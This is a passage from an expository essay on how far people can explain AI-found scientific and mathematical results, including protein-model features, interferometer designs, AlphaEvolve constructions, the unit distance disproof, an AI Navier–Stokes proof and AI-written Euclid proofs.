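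A feature can also accurately describe what the network has learned and still not be a discovery, because the network may have learned to recognise a family of related proteins, or contamination in a sequence database. The altered-binding-site test is a reason not to assume that whatever a protein model relies on is a physical cause.

The two readings lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them. The easiest check is to train several autoencoders of different sizes, on more than one protein model, and keep only the features that reappear. Running the same procedure on a network with random, untrained values would show how many seemingly meaningful features come from the sequences and the autoencoder alone. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) tested autoencoders on simulated data. The true variables behind such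 data are known, so researchers can see which of them an autoencoder recovers and where it fails.

Next, researchers would need to change the feature inside the model, as in the zinc-finger experiment, to check whether the model uses it. Even if it does, that would not prove anything about proteins.

Only an experiment on real proteins can settle that. Researchers would have to write down in advance what the feature seems to mark, find it in proteins unrelated to those the idea came from, and mutate the amino acids it picks out. They should compare the effects with those of mutating other amino acids that evolution has preserved equally well, because a model trained on evolutionary data will tend to pick out preserved positions, and mutations there are often harmful. The prediction has to come before the experiment because, with 16,384 features and a 5% threshold for significance, about 800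 would appear linked to any given property by chance.

The nanobody candidates would be a good place to start because their melting temperatures are easy to measure and a laboratory could make versions with and without each suspected amino acid. If the amino acids also helped in unrelated nanobodies, biologists would still have to work out why before they had a concept they could use elsewhere.

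## Can people work out why machine-found designs and constructions succeed?

People can test whether a machine-found construction works without knowing how anyone would have thought of it. This makes it easier to judge than an unnamed feature in a protein model, because biologists cannot yet tell whether such a feature means anything. Whether people can explain why a construction works has varied a lot from case to case.

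### Gravitational-wave detectors

Detectors such as LIGO, in the United States, send laser light down two arms at right angles, each 4 km long. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm while shortening the other, which changes how the light from the two arms combines. Physicists designed this layout themselves, but even ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways.

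*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025) describes a computer search for better gravitational wave detectors. The search started from a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so the search could reach very different layouts just by adjusting numbers, up to 187 of them for a three-by-three grid. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times (4.1³) the volume of space,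 so it should detect about 69 times as many mergers.

Researchers have tested the designs only in simulation so far, and the search could exploit gaps in the simulation. When they computed sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced designs with narrow peaks at those frequencies. The researchers also found that their simplified designs had far too much thermal noise, and had to optimise them again with longer distances between the mirrors. So testing a design that nobody understands still requires some knowledge of how it might fail.

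To explain the detector designs, Krenn and colleagues first simplified them by making each optical element as transparent or as reflective as possible and keeping the change if sensitivity hardly fell. This usually left only a few lasers, and the researchers could then recognise what the remaining parts did. Most of the designs they examined shared an unusual layout in which two lasers feed the arms separately, instead of one laser feeding both through a central beam splitter. Two beams of light leave the corner where the arms meet. If the lasers are exactly half a cycle out of step, the laser light has opposite signs in the two beams, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign in both. Closing off one beam with a mirror therefore makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up in the other.

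A design for detecting supernovae also uses the pressure of light on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. This pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but the noise much less. The researchers confirmed this by making the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, so that light could not move them. They recognised the effect as a more general form of the optical spring, which physicists had already applied to LIGO's layout.

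The researchers explained three designs in detail. For the least intuitive, the neutron-star design, they explained a simpler version with half the sensitivity of the one the search found. They published the full collection hoping that other physicists would find new ideas in it. Some designs remain unexplained, including the ones that physicists studied for half a year.

Krenn's earlier work on quantum experiments suggests that how easily people can understand a design depends a lot on how it is written down. In 2017 his program found a new way to make entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI, reports that people first dismissed some of the program's proposed experiments as impossible, but later work validated them. Krenn and Champion describe a later program,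 Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary line. When it solved a problem about entangling particles with two possible states each, the physicists immediately saw why the solution worked and extended it to particles with more states. This is the developers' own account, but it suggests that at least some of the weeks they usually spend on a design go into finding the idea among unnecessary parts.

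### Cap sets and short programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was built to look for short programs. Its best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in line. Three different points are in line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

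In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. None of them contains a 2, so no three of them can have three different values in any coordinate. Three of them could be in line only if they agreed in every coordinate, which would make them the same point. The same argument works in any number of dimensions *n* and gives a cap set of 2ⁿ points. In eight dimensions that is 256 points, but the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496, and FunSearch found one with 512.

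This is easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to confirm, for each of the 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

FunSearch searches for a program that generates the points, which makes the result much easier to explain than the points alone, a list of 4,096 digits. A language model writes many variations of a short function, an automatic test scores the set that each one generates, and the better functions go back to the model for further changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, note that these functions have at most 10 to 20 lines. That is too short to list 512 points, so the function has to contain some kind of rule. They suggest that searching among programs helps to avoid the countless messy mathematical objects that are merely quite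 good, because those often do not have short programs, while many elegant objects do.

FunSearch's developers noticed an unexpected symmetry in the code of one good program. They limited the search to cap sets with that symmetry and got better results. However, a program that builds a cap set does not show why no larger one exists.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole files of code. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems in two ways. In *search mode*, it looks for programs that search for better objects, and each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The final object may come from a long series of such programs, and it need not have a simple description. In *generaliser mode*, a single program has to produce a good construction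 for every size of the problem, and its score is an average over many sizes.

Generaliser mode produced the clearest explanations. One problem uses arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after *p* − 1. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule, based on the squares modulo *p*, for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The set has

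*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, so for *p* = 5 it has 53 of the 125 points in the space. Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

Deep Think's proof for four dimensions revealed a connection with elliptic curves, which number theorists have long studied. This connection explains why the formula for the set's size includes an error term that grows like *p*^(3/2). AlphaProof could not handle the proof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one that they had not given it, except in a three-dimensional part of the space.

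For a related problem about Nikodym sets, researchers started from AlphaEvolve's construction but ended up understanding one of their own instead. AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and some random choices, and got a better construction. Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

Other results are still just numbers, without an explanation. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. Its coordinates are rounded, but the overlaps are so small that mathematicians can prove an exact arrangement exists nearby. People therefore know that 593 spheres fit, but not why. Another problem is to find a function that, when combined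 with itself in a certain way, comes as close as possible to a flat-topped block. AlphaEvolve found a function with 50,000 steps that raised the best score from about 0.90 to 0.961, where 1 is the upper limit. Georgiev and colleagues describe the function as highly irregular and hard even to plot, and they don't interpret it.

They also tried both modes on the problem of sliding *n* thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known human scheme within an hour or two for particular values of *n*. The human scheme has a pattern that repeats at smaller scales, but AlphaEvolve's arrangements looked irregular. When the researchers asked for a short, readable program that worked for every *n*, AlphaEvolve's programs did worse than the human scheme for large *n*. The programs improved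 after the researchers suggested the human scheme as a starting point.

So whether a result comes with a formula depends partly on what researchers ask for. But search mode can still give people something to explain. Its constructions for another problem, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a second paper by Tao. When the researchers wanted readable programs, giving AlphaEvolve less information could help. They showed it the best known solutions only for small sizes, and its programs generalised better.

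### The unit distance problem

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the best example of people explaining an AI system's idea. According to OpenAI (2026), the disproof came from a general-purpose model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. Two mathematicians at OpenAI checked the proof and asked others to check it too, including Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved and soon convinced himself that the proof was right. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published to accompany the announcement, contains a shorter proof and comments from each of its nine authors.

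The new construction grew out of Erdős's grid. We can treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. In this number system, some primes split into pairs of factors:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*).

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. The four choices, each turned through 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, give 16 such points. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, these distances become 1. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of points at the chosen distance but also lengthens that distance, so the grid has to be much larger. That is why the number of unit distances in Erdős's construction grows only slightly faster than the number of points in the grid.

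A number theorist might try replacing this number system with a richer one, called a number field, which contains the solutions of more complicated equations. A field's degree measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions. The natural approach is to fix a field and use more and more of its points. But Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this gives Erdős's result again with any field, so there seems to be no reason to try other fields.

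OpenAI's model instead fixed the primes and let the degree grow. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, the single prime 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors. Choosing one from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations, and using each pair *k* times gives (*k* + 1)^*f*. These factors are not quite numbers, and many combinations do not lead to numbers of length 1. But for a well-chosen sequence of fields, there is a constant *r* such that at least 1/*r*^(2*f*) of the combinations do. This gives at least *u*^*f* numbers of length 1, where *u* = (*k* + 1)/*r*², and a large enough *k* makes *u* as large as we like.

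The numbers in the field whose denominators are limited in a certain way form a regular lattice in 2*f* dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points inside a box and projects them onto the plane. Adding a number of length 1 to one of these points gives another point exactly one unit away, usually still inside the box. Because of a symmetry of the chosen fields, a number with length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in each of the other planes that make up the 2*f* dimensions, so adding it cannot move a point far in any direction.

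The box contains at most *A*^*f* points and at least ½*B*^*f* pairs at unit distance, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. If *u* is large enough, *B* is greater than *A*. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, for example, then as *f* grew, the number of pairs would be at least about the number of points raised to the power log 110/log 100, or 1.02. Erdős had conjectured that no fixed power above 1 was possible.

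The proof still needs infinitely many fields for which *r* stays the same and 101 keeps splitting completely. Number theorists already knew how to construct them, using methods that go back to the 1960s.

Because people understood the idea, they could improve it quickly. The model had used several primes, and after reading its proof, Sawin saw that one was enough. The shorter proof gives a power only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin refined each step and reached 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). An online discussion about the best possible power, cited in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

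None of the nine mathematicians describes the idea as foreign to human mathematics. In Alon and colleagues, Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group would have found a counterexample in the same amount of time if anyone had given them a reason to look for one. Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His first hint is to look for a counterexample, and a later one is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He suspects the full list would be fairly short.

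These judgments benefit from hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. He had tried to build a counterexample from fields of limited degree and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but the prospect frightened him because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

A second AI system may have reached the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a group of agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, found the same central structure after 15 rounds of exploration. This fits the view that different learners find the same concepts, but the people who ran the system already knew that the conjecture was false. If they asked the system to look for a counterexample, they gave it the first of Gowers's hints.

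Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof improves our understanding of discrete geometry. His reason is that it shows how much number theory can contribute to such problems but introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Mathematicians can now say why Erdős's conjecture fails, but they still don't know the true maximum, which could be anywhere from about *n*^1.014 to *n*^(4/3).

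### Which features made explanation possible?

Having a family of cases seems to have helped people most in explaining these results. A single result such as 593 might depend on a lucky arrangement in one dimension, but a rule that works for infinitely many primes, or for fields of ever larger degree, probably has a reason that people can look for. Short descriptions also helped, such as a 20-line function or a detector design with its unnecessary mirrors removed. Symmetry reduced the number of things to explain, and in the unit distance problem it was part of the explanation.

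People also did best when they recognised something they already knew, such as an optical spring or an elliptic curve. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about whether machines use concepts that people lack, since a design based on such a concept would be among the hardest to explain. The failures don't settle the question either, because an irregular function with 50,000 steps may contain no idea, only a large number of well-chosen values.

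Researchers can often get short or general results by asking for them, but this can make the results worse. Simplifying the neutron-star detector halved its sensitivity. On the triangle problem, AlphaEvolve's unreadable arrangements beat a human scheme, but its readable programs initially did worse than that scheme. People will have a reason to keep the version they cannot explain when performance matters more than understanding, as it may for an engineer who has to build the detector.

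## Can mathematicians understand a long proof written by AI?

Mathematicians understood the unit distance proof within days, but its main idea fits on a page or two. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* says the reason to want a proof is that it provides "not only certitude, but also understanding". OpenAI's proof came with code that a computer could check, so mathematicians were fairly sure the result was right well before they could explain why.

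### A fluid with a force acting on it

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = *ν*Δ*u* + *f*,  ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and *f* is any force from outside, such as the push of a propeller. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The others give its causes, which are differences in pressure, friction with the surrounding fluid and the outside force. The equation ∇·*u* = 0 means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

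A solution blows up if the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (Duraiswami, 2026) states OpenAI's theorem exactly. For any positive viscosity, a smooth force acting in a bounded region for a limited time can make the solution for a fluid initially at rest blow up at time 1. The motion is smooth until then, and the total energy never exceeds a fixed limit.

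This is hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the outside force, but that force will normally become infinite too. A smooth force and all its rates of change must stay finite at time 1, so the huge terms in the equations have to cancel almost perfectly.

The prize problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would settle it. In versions A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in space that repeats periodically. In versions C and D, which cover the same two settings, some fluid with a smooth outside force does not stay smooth. OpenAI says it has proved C and D, and it does not intend to claim the prize. A and B could still be true, because they concern fluids with no outside force. Duraiswami points out that in practice engineers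 solve the unforced equations, to which the theorem does not apply.

So people can state the result exactly, in terms that mathematicians already used.

### Ten thousand agents and no author to ask

OpenAI began the project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents, which ran on an unreleased model. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity and no outside force, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and used another program to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion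 output tokens (small pieces of text). GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce and check a 616,000-line version of the proof in Lean.

By OpenAI's account, people chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but the agents did the mathematics. Unlike with most difficult papers, a reader who got stuck in this one had nobody to ask what a step was for.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also been using AI to look for blow-up. By late August they had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for a fluid with a smooth outside force but no viscosity. According to Scientific American, the AI's explanation in English was barely readable, so they began working through the proof step by step. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Buckmaster was able to explain the main ideas to Terence Tao in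 a half-hour phone call. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it has admitted, but OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before it was public.

The first readers of OpenAI's proof got much less out of it. The day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think any human had completely verified the proof. Two weeks later, James Maynard of Oxford still found it very difficult to extract any understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine,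 or how one idea leads to another. But he thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Maynard, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they warned that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics. Maynard told NPR that the aim had never been only to answer the question, and that what mattered was the human understanding behind the answer. OpenAI then set up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and share new results, but the group will have no say in how fast the company pursues them.

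Two weeks is a short time to judge a proof of this size. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only other Millennium Prize problem solved by then, in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians took until 2006 to publish full accounts of it, which were far longer than his papers.

### A shrinking vortex

People had begun to make progress with OpenAI's proof. Duraiswami, a computer scientist who no longer works on the Navier–Stokes equations, read it on 12 September and recognised the geometry of a flow between porous cylinders that he and a colleague had solved in 1998. That month, two specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first part of a readable version, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), and the second part followed in November.

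The main part of the flow is a vortex around an axis. Fluid spirals inwards, spins faster as it gets closer, like a skater pulling in her arms, and escapes along the axis. The whole pattern shrinks as it speeds up. Lei and Ren describe its size using a length *λ*, which at the middle of the vortex is the square root of the time left. Apart from constant factors, the vortex has

width *λ*, height *λ*^(1−*δ*) and speed *λ*^(−1−*δ*),

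where *δ* is a fixed positive number below 1/200. Its volume is about the width squared times the height, or *λ*^(3−*δ*). Its energy is proportional to the volume times the speed squared, which comes to *λ*^(1−3*δ*). The energy of the vortex therefore shrinks towards zero even as its speed becomes infinite.

The height shrinks slightly more slowly than the width, so the vortex gets longer relative to its width. OpenAI compares it to spaghetti, but with *δ* = 1/200, a vortex that has become a million times narrower is only about 7% more elongated. The proof depends on this small effect, which makes friction along the axis weaker than the main terms by a factor of *λ*^(2*δ*). The proof can therefore leave that friction out at first and correct for it later.

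Near the axis, the vortex needs almost no outside force. Far from the axis, it is an ordinary swirl that viscosity gradually slows, and it needs none. But in a ring between these two regions, the terms of the equation do not balance. The shortfall grows like *λ*^(−3−*δ*) as the vortex shrinks, so an outside force would have to become infinite to make up for it.

### Ripples that carry momentum

OpenAI's proof makes up the shortfall by adding small ripples to the flow in the ring. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the ripple can still move momentum from one place to another. Suppose its outward velocity is *a* cos *φ* and its velocity around the axis is *b* cos *φ*, where *φ* goes through many cycles over a short distance. The product of the two velocities averages to *ab*/2, because cos² *φ* averages to ½. If *a* and *b* are both positive, fluid moving outwards goes round faster than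 average and fluid moving inwards goes round more slowly, so the ripple carries rotation outwards. Engineers use the same effect, called Reynolds stress, to describe turbulence.

The ripples help only if they can grow without a large outside force of their own, and they can because the vortex amplifies them. Neighbouring layers of the vortex move at different speeds, and this shear makes a suitable ripple grow until viscosity damps it, as Lei and Ren explain in their second part.

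The balance between shear and viscosity determines the size of the ripples. The shear acts at a rate of *λ*^(−2−*δ*), the speed of the vortex divided by its width. Viscosity damps a ripple at a rate proportional to the inverse square of its wavelength. The two rates match when the wavelength is about *λ*^(1+*δ*/2), slightly less than the width of the vortex, and the proof uses this wavelength. Each ripple then grows and dies away quickly, so the proof can keep it within a small region.

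To make up the shortfall, the ripples also need the right speed. The product of two ripple velocities has to be about *λ*^(−2−*δ*), so each has to be about *λ*^(−1−*δ*/2). The shortfall is larger than this product by a factor of 1/*λ* because it measures how quickly the flow of momentum changes across the ring. The ripples' speed is therefore about *λ*^(*δ*/2) times the vortex's, which makes them slower. They also stay inside the ring, so the fluid just outside the ring still blows up.

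The ripples must also carry momentum in the right direction. Both the motion around the axis and the motion along it need correcting, so the missing momentum flow has two components at each point. The vortex limits the directions that a ripple can supply, and making a ripple *a* times as strong multiplies its contribution by *a*², which is never negative. Suppose one family of ripples contributes in the direction (1, 1) and another in (−1, 1). Together they can supply (1, 3), which is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (−1, 1), but not (3, 1), which would take a negative amount of (−1, 1). The possible directions form a cone, and the vortex must be shaped to keep the missing momentum flow inside this cone everywhere in the ring.

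Smaller errors remain once the ripples are in place, and they can point in any direction. The proof removes them by adding weak ripples with the same pattern as the existing ones. If a ripple's strength changes from *a* to *a* + *b*, its contribution changes by 2*ab* + *b*², and 2*ab* can be positive or negative. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.01, 2*ab* gives the wanted change of −0.02, and *b*² leaves an error of only 0.0001 for the next round. Each round also has to repair other errors, such as those in the pressure. After enough rounds, the remaining force and all its derivatives vanish faster than any chosen power of *λ*. Adding up the whole series of corrections gives a force that stays smooth through the moment of blow-up.

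### How much of the proof can people explain?

Most of these ingredients were familiar. Lei and Ren link the growth of the ripples to a known condition for instability in long vortices. They also compare the use of ripples with convex integration, a method that adds fast oscillations to a flow to produce a chosen average effect. The ripples in OpenAI's proof have less freedom because they have to obey the equations for small disturbances of this particular vortex, and the cone comes from that restriction.

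The first attempts to relate the proof to known ideas were less accurate. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that both AI-assisted teams had relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build singularities from an infinite cascade of layers. Lei and Ren say that such constructions use the existing flow to amplify finer and finer layers, whereas OpenAI's ripples supply momentum to a vortex that is already collapsing. A reader who took the cascade as an explanation of OpenAI's proof would have misunderstood it, though the agents may well have learned from the earlier work.

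Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they changed parts of the argument as well as the wording. The ripples can grow only where a number *κ*, which compares the shear in the vortex with its rotation, is above 2. Lei and Ren introduce a simpler, linear model of the vortex's core in which *κ* is above 3 at the edge of the core. They then show that *κ* stays at 2.5 or more under the full equations. A reader can therefore see why ripples can grow where the ring begins. In the second part, they match all of the ring's missing momentum at once, whereas OpenAI's proof started with only the largest part. They also recalculate the pressure only once per round.

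Their version is not shorter than the original. The two parts together have more than 280 pages, although the plan takes only a few pages to explain. During the roughly two months that specialists spent on this one proof, OpenAI released more than 700 further papers.

Part of the proof is still hard to explain briefly. The vortex has to keep the missing momentum inside the cone. It also has to satisfy five integral conditions at every height, because otherwise the leftover force would extend outside the ring. Lei and Ren meet these conditions by joining about a dozen pieces and then adjusting the result. Duraiswami tried to compute a vortex of this kind numerically, with help from Anthropic's Claude. His best one satisfied the integral conditions to within 0.2%, but every smooth profile he tried failed the cone condition, which the proof meets by changing the shear in a separate step. Duraiswami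 also found that the ring lies at distances from the axis that no computation can reach, so a simulation is unlikely to give anyone an intuition for it.

People now understand the mechanism by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because someone who has followed it can tell without calculating that a vortex with too little shear could not feed its ripples and would need an infinite force. But they have no short reason to expect that a vortex meeting all the conditions exists. The only reason so far is that somebody has built one, as with the list of configurations in the four-colour proof.

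This is much better than the first reactions suggested. Soon after the announcement, Gamburd wrote in an essay that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof, though he presumed that people still could. This proof turned out to be one that people can follow, but he expects AI systems to produce proofs before long that are too strange and intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

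### The paper and the code do not match

Mathematicians believed the theorem early on because the Lean code compiled, meaning that the computer accepted every step. That is strong evidence for the theorem, provided that the code states it correctly, but much weaker evidence that the 166 pages people were trying to read are correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain the difference with a small example, the claim that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1. When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, it instead returned a correct proof based on the true factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong.

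They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions made up of repeating waves in two directions. To solve an equation there, the proof divides each wave by (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the wave's frequencies. This number can be small. For *k*₁ = 12 and *k*₂ = −5 it is about −0.03, so the division makes that wave about 34 times as large. To control the sum of all the waves, the paper requires a bound on four more derivatives of the original function than of the solution. The Lean code requires five because it bounds the sum less tightly, so it proves a weaker statement than the one in the paper.

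The other main difference is in the bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound uses one quantity, while the code's uses two and follows from a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

The missing derivative is probably harmless, because the functions in the proof are smooth and have as many derivatives as anyone needs. It matters more that readers cannot treat the paper as a translation of a computer-checked proof. Hansen himself thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, the proof that Lean has checked may differ from the one that people have been learning to understand.

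Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns arbitrary texts, so it doesn't rule out comparing one paper with one piece of code, and AI can help with that. When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to Lemma 8.6 and asked for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

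Lei and Ren's version gives mathematicians another way to check the written argument. It follows the paper's construction and restates the estimates in a form that specialists can examine. People can rely on the Lean code for the theorem itself, but readers still have to check the explanation.

### A claim about the unforced equations

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on the question that OpenAI's theorem had left open. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. Without it, other mathematicians can read the argument and may come to understand its main idea, but they cannot check the whole proof.

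## Is the difficulty in the concepts, the writing or the quantity?

Experts struggled for weeks with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, yet most of its ingredients turned out to be familiar. A proof can therefore be hard to follow without using any concept that people lack. It may be badly written, or the people who could explain it may have too many other proofs to read. The cause matters because editing can fix bad writing, and more readers or more time can clear a backlog, but neither would help much if AI systems reasoned with concepts that people could not learn.

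### Proving Euclid again

Human and AI reasoning are easiest to compare when both prove the same theorems from the same materials. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, using Euclid's *Elements*, which derives 465 propositions from 5 postulates, 5 common notions (general rules about equality and size) and 132 definitions. A dataset based on Thomas Heath's English translation lists what each of Euclid's proofs relies on.

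Li and colleagues had AI models go through the whole book five times, three with Claude Opus 4.6 and one each with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A separate agent worked on each proposition. It received the statement and a list of what it could cite, but none of Euclid's proofs, and it had to record everything it used.

The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of citations the proofs share by the number of different citations in the two combined. If Euclid cites three theorems, and an AI proof cites the same three plus five definitions and postulates, the overlap is 3/8, or about 0.38. The Opus proofs had an average overlap of about 0.37 with Euclid's and about 0.68 with one another. The second figure compares Opus only with itself, so it shows that Opus is consistent, not that all AI systems prove things alike. But Li and colleagues report that proofs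 by different models also overlapped more with one another, on the whole, than with the human proofs.

Much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.68 probably comes from extra citations. Euclid's proofs average about four citations and the Opus proofs nearly eight, so even if Opus had cited everything Euclid did, the overlap would be only about 0.5. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in Euclid's. Heath's text leaves many of these unstated, but the agents had instructions to list them.

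An AI judge therefore also checked whether each pair of proofs went through the same key intermediate conclusions. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's path at a different level of detail, and about 27% took a different route. Nearly all the rest had exactly the same citations as Euclid's. Of the two newer models, Fable 5.1 took a different route in only 7% of its proofs, while Astra did so in 35%. Two of the researchers reviewed 18 of the proofs that the judge had classed as taking different routes and agreed every time, though they found four of them borderline.

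The AI proof of Proposition 18 of Book V has no citations in common with Euclid's, but a student could follow either. The proposition is that if *a* : *b* = *c* : *d*, then (*a* + *b*) : *b* = (*c* + *d*) : *d*. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof goes back to his definition of equal ratios, which is that for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* compares with *nb* (greater, equal or less) in the same way as *mc* compares with *nd*. An argument of this kind is short in modern notation. To compare *m*(*a* + *b*) with *nb*, we subtract *mb* from both, which leaves *ma* and (*n* − *m*)*b*. Doing the same for the other ratio leaves *mc* and (*n* − *m*)*d*. If *n* is greater than *m*, the two comparisons have the same result by the definition. If it isn't, *m*(*a* + *b*) is greater than *nb* and *m*(*c* + *d*) is greater than *nd*.

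Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". When the routes differed, about 47% of the citations found only in the AI proof were to earlier material that Euclid's own citations depend on. The AI often rebuilt part of the proof of a theorem that Euclid simply cited. Some of this would happen by chance, because so much of the book depends on the early propositions. When the researchers told Astra to prefer established theorems, its citations hardly changed.

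The agents could cite only Euclid's material, so the experiment could not have revealed a concept that people lack. It also didn't test whether people found the AI proofs harder to follow. It does suggest that Opus's proofs differ more from Euclid's as the problems get harder. The share that took a different route rose from 10% for Euclid's shortest proofs to 69% for his longest, and research proofs are usually much longer than any of his.

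So the case that the difficulty lies in unfamiliar concepts is weak so far. But as with machine-found designs, any proof that relied on such a concept would be among the hardest to explain.

### Repeated arguments and missing definitions

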